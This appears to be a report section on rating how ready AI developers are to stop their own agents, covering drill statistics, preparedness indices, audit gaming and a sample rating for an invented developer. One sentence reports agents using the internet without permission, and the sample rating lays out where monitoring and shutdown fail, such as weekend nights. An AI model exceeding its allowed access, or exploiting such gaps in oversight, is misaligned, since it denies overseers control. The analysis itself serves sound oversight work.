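A checklist records whether items such as a shutdown procedure or a duty roster exist. It is quick to complete, and two assessors will usually give the same answers. But it doesn't show whether the items work or how much each one matters. A developer with 19 of 20 items scores 95 per cent even if the missing item is a way to stop its agents.

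A maturity scale describes how well established a practice is. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published an influential one in 1991, with five levels from "initial", where success depends on individual effort, to "optimizing", where the organisation continually improves its methods. Such a scale helps a developer decide what to build next, but it doesn't measure how quickly a process works, and a fully documented, regularly reviewed shutdown process can still take six hours.

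A performance statement reports results, for example "contains a Level 3 incident within one hour in nine of ten trials". This is closest to what a regulator needs to know, but it omits the trial conditions, when timing began and what happened in the tenth trial. The developer may have taken 61 minutes or never stopped the agent. The statement also covers only the kinds of incident that were tested.

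West and Gologorsky (2026), in *Train as you fight*, argue that credentials and training completion rates are somewhat informative about a cybersecurity team, but that comparable exercises show progress better. In their example, an analyst completes a technical lab with 50 per cent accuracy in four hours, and a similar lab 24 days later with 75 per cent accuracy in three hours. This is convincing evidence of progress only if the second lab was as hard as the first. It probably makes sense to put a statement of performance at the top of a readiness rating, and to use checklists and maturity scales to find the reasons for any poor performance.

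### Why averages mislead

Suppose a response has five steps: detect the problem, reach the engineer, decide to act, stop the agents and confirm that they have stopped. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the whole response succeeds only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). The average score across the steps is 90 per cent, but the response fails in about two incidents out of five. For the whole response to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

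An average can also stay the same while readiness changes. If four steps always work and the fifth works half the time, the average is again 90 per cent, but the whole response works only 50 per cent of the time.

The steps may not be independent. If all five always fail together, perhaps because they rely on the same login system, the response works 90 per cent of the time. If no two ever fail in the same incident, it works only 50 per cent of the time. The assessor can't tell from the separate scores where in this range the developer falls, so some tests of the whole response are also needed.

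### What a run of successful drills shows

After ten drills without a failure, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 26 per cent. At a rate of 26 per cent, ten drills in a row would still succeed about one time in 20, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. For *n* drills without a failure, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. Thirty drills without a failure lower the limit to about 10 per cent, and a developer would need 299 to show a failure rate below 1 per cent.

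One failure in ten trials changes the figures considerably. The true success rate could then be as low as 61 per cent at the same level of confidence.

These calculations assume that the drills are independent, but they rarely are. Ten drills in one afternoon test the same people on the same equipment, and after the first drill everyone knows what is coming. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of drills by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of drills in each session and *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results within a session are. Thirty drills in three sessions of ten, with *r* at 0.5, count as 30/5.5, or about five and a half, independent drills. Even if all 30 succeeded, the true failure rate could be just over 40 per cent.

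Drills are also seldom typical of real incidents. A developer that holds them all in office hours tests its response in only 40 of the week's 168 hours. If that response never fails in those hours but fails 30 per cent of the time in the other 128, the developer will have a perfect drill record and still fail in 23 per cent of incidents that start at random times. Drill results also go out of date as models and staff change. A few unannounced drills at varied times are better evidence of readiness than many drills held at convenient times.

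### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index is a cautionary example from public health, on a much larger scale. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in late 2019, shortly before COVID-19 began to spread. The index used public information to score 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, with 34 indicators in six categories. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the average was about 40.

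Early comparisons reflected badly on the Global Health Security Index. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, by their COVID-19 cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. Countries ranked higher in the index tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.41. However, the method crudely gave all four measures equal weight, and the data include an impossible recovery rate of 124 per cent for New Zealand and a rate below 1 per cent for the United Kingdom that probably reflects missing records.

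Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, also tested the scores that outside experts give countries under the WHO's evaluation scheme. Neither these scores nor the index was a good predictor of how soon a country found its first COVID-19 case or how many of its people had died of the disease by 1 July 2020. Countries with more exposure to travellers from China found cases sooner, whatever their scores. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths per million people.

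The correlation between index scores and death rates also changed over time. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) tracked it in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

Better-prepared countries also count more of their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared death rates 300 days after each country's first case. For each 10-point rise in the index, reported deaths were 3 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Deaths were 7 per cent lower after correcting for missing data and 10 per cent lower after also adjusting for age, though the last result was only borderline statistically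 significant.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) is the study most favourable to the index. It uses estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without a pandemic) for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, and divides each country's figure by the deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the US rate. A country with 30,000 excess deaths, where US rates would imply 20,000, gets a ratio of 1.5. The correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before this adjustment for age and −0.39 after it. With national income held constant, every five additional points in the index were associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37).

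That relation is real, but it disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimates of excess deaths with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. NTI, which helps to produce the index, also took part in the study, as the GHS Index website acknowledges. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. The United States, first in the index, had only the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

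Even after adjusting for age and under-reporting, studies do not always find that higher preparedness scores go with lower mortality. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021, using data from the same institute but adjusting for many more background factors. It found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either infections or the share of infected people who died, while greater trust in government and in other people went with fewer infections. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did find lower excess mortality in higher-scoring countries in 2020 and 2021, but the relation weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. Geography may matter as well, since PHCC, a public health research and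 communication centre in New Zealand, reports that the index predicted lower mortality except on islands.

The studies suggest that the index can roughly separate well-resourced, well-governed countries from others but can't predict which of two rich countries will cope better. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, its strongest category was "risk environment", which includes the effectiveness of government and confidence in it. The indicator for exercising response plans had no statistically significant relation to deaths. It recorded whether countries held exercises more than how well they did in them, so the result is weak evidence against exercises but a good reason not to award points for merely holding one.

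### Existing ratings of AI readiness

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It has no separate domain for emergency response. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* explains that seven experts reviewed public material and companies' survey answers on 37 indicators, and that the final grades are averages of their judgements, not findings from an independent audit. The index therefore mostly measures what companies promise and disclose, which matters and is reasonable for the index's purpose.

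The evidence window closed on 3 June 2026. About a week earlier, OpenAI staff had noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the company had not told the public, so nobody relying on published documents could have taken that warning into account.

Not answering a survey may also lower a company's grade, even if its practices are sound. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, and Axios reports that three of the four received failing grades overall. Mistral, which came last, told reporters that the framework does not suit its open models. That objection is fair for indicators designed for models that run only on a company's own machines. But a developer cannot withdraw an open model after releasing it, which seriously limits containment, and an assessor should record that limit in the readiness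 rating.

The index also averages its domain grades. No company received higher than a B+ for information sharing or a D+ for existential safety. Those grades are worth 3.3 and 1.3 on the index's grade-point scale, so a company with both would average 2.3, a C+.

Checking the index against later incidents, as researchers did for the health index, would be almost impossible. With nine companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.39, researchers would need about 50 companies and incident counts that did not depend on how hard each company had looked for incidents.

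SANS, which trains cybersecurity staff, offers a nine-question self-check based on a July 2026 attack by AI agents. It is for organisations that such agents might attack, so it doesn't cover whether a developer can stop its own agents. Its questions test performance more directly than the index's domains do. One is whether anybody would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. For another, the team picks a service account at random and times how long it takes to find out what the account did in the last 90 days and what it can reach. Others cover when the team last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper", and whether it has rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week.

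But SANS records only what people say, and the answers stay in the user's browser, where nobody else can check them. SANS calls the page a "directional self-check, not an audit" and recommends its own courses to fill the gaps. The score is also a count out of nine, so a team that did well on everything except the Saturday alert would get eight, even though its response would not begin until Monday. The questions would be a good start for an inspection if someone outside the team timed the response.

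### Gaming and self-assessment

Otherwise honest people can give false answers when they assess themselves. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras (2015) of the US Army War College found that army officers routinely certified training they had not completed, because the army demanded more than they had time to do. According to an earlier study at the college, company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory activities into 256 available days. If a developer asks an overworked safety team to confirm 200 controls every month, the team will probably confirm them all, whether or not it has checked them.

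A developer could game a measure of speed in a different way, by delaying the declaration of an incident or calling it Level 2 instead of Level 3. English hospitals did something similar when they had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could meet the target. An assessor can prevent such gaming by developers by planting the event and timing the response from that moment.

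A developer can also choose which results to show. If its response works 70 per cent of the time, it has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding in at least nine of ten trials. If the developer runs five sets of ten and reports only the best, its chance of being able to claim "nine of ten" rises to 55 per cent. The developer should therefore register every trial with the assessor beforehand.

### Independent auditors and published scores

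The best argument for independent auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit than auditors whom the plants chose and paid. An outside audit may therefore be little better than a self-assessment if the developer selects and pays the auditor.

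Independent auditors would face the same shortage of experts and risk of leaks as Ortega's proposed agency, and some may hope to work for the developers they inspect. An inspection can also be independent without testing performance. Haider and colleagues found that the WHO's external evaluations, which involve visiting experts, correlated closely with the desk-based index (0.82) and did not predict COVID-19 deaths any better than the index did. Auditors should therefore run some tests themselves, at times they choose.

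Publishing scores would let customers and legislators compare developers, but the evidence that publication works is weaker than often assumed. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) concluded that posting hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20 per cent. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the data and attributed the apparent effect to an earlier salmonella outbreak. Publication can also lead developers to hide problems, and a criminal who read that nobody at a developer answers on weekend nights would know when to attack.

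A fair compromise would be to publish the overall rating, its expiry date and the kinds of evidence behind it immediately. The auditor would also give the regulator the full file right away, but would publish each weakness only once the developer had repaired it or after 90 days, whichever came first. The deadline might need exceptions for weaknesses that outsiders could exploit, but without a deadline a developer could keep a weakness secret by never repairing it.

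### A one-page rating

The developer in this example is invented. A result is "met" if the developer succeeds in at least 90 per cent of tests and no other evidence contradicts this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At any time of the week, the developer cuts outside access for every agent running the same model within 60 minutes of one agent's first contact with an outside system |
| Rating | Not ready on weekend nights; partly ready at other times |
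| Confidence | Low for weekend nights, moderate for other times |
| Weakest link | The duty engineer answered only half the calls on weekend nights |
| Assessors | Two, whom an industry fund chose and paid; they reached the same rating separately |
| Developer's reply | It has improved the monitor since the slow alarm in March, but nobody has retested it |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the developer changes its model family or cloud host |

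| Step and time limit | Evidence | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises the alarm: 15 minutes | It caught 36 of 40 planted actions in time, but took 52 minutes in a real incident in March | Partly met | Moderate |
| Engineer answers: 10 minutes | Engineers answered 3 of 6 unannounced calls on weekend nights and 14 of 14 at other times | Not met on weekend nights | Low for weekend nights, moderate otherwise |
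| Engineer decides to act: 10 minutes | Engineers judged 27 of 30 written cases correctly, but only 33 of 40 staff said they would halt a costly run without asking | Partly met | Low |
| Engineer stops the agents and cuts access: 15 minutes | Staff succeeded in 12 of 12 drills, all on weekdays | Met | Moderate |
| Cloud host isolates the machines if the stop command fails: 5 minutes | The contract permits it, but the host was in time in only 2 of 4 tests | Not met | Low |

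If the first four steps are independent, the developer's estimated chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1, or about 40 per cent, on weekend nights and 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × 1, or 81 per cent, at other times. If weekend nights make up 16 of the week's 168 hours, the average is 77 per cent. Reporting only this respectable average would hide the worst problem, the low chance of success on weekend nights.

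All of these estimates are rough. The results of six calls are compatible with a true answering rate anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. The March incident suggests that 90 per cent may be too high an estimate for the monitor, and 12 successful drills can't show that the shutdown always works. The assessors have also never tested the response from start to finish, so they don't know whether the steps tend to fail together.

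The developer can still use the rating to decide what to fix first. If the monitor caught 95 per cent of events instead of 90, the estimate for weekend nights would rise only to about 43 per cent. If the alarm automatically stopped the agents and cut their access, nobody would have to answer the phone or make a decision first, and the estimate would rise to about 90 per cent at all hours, provided the stop was reliable. But the developer would have to accept more false alarms. The assessors should change the rating only after they have planted several events on weekend nights and timed the response.
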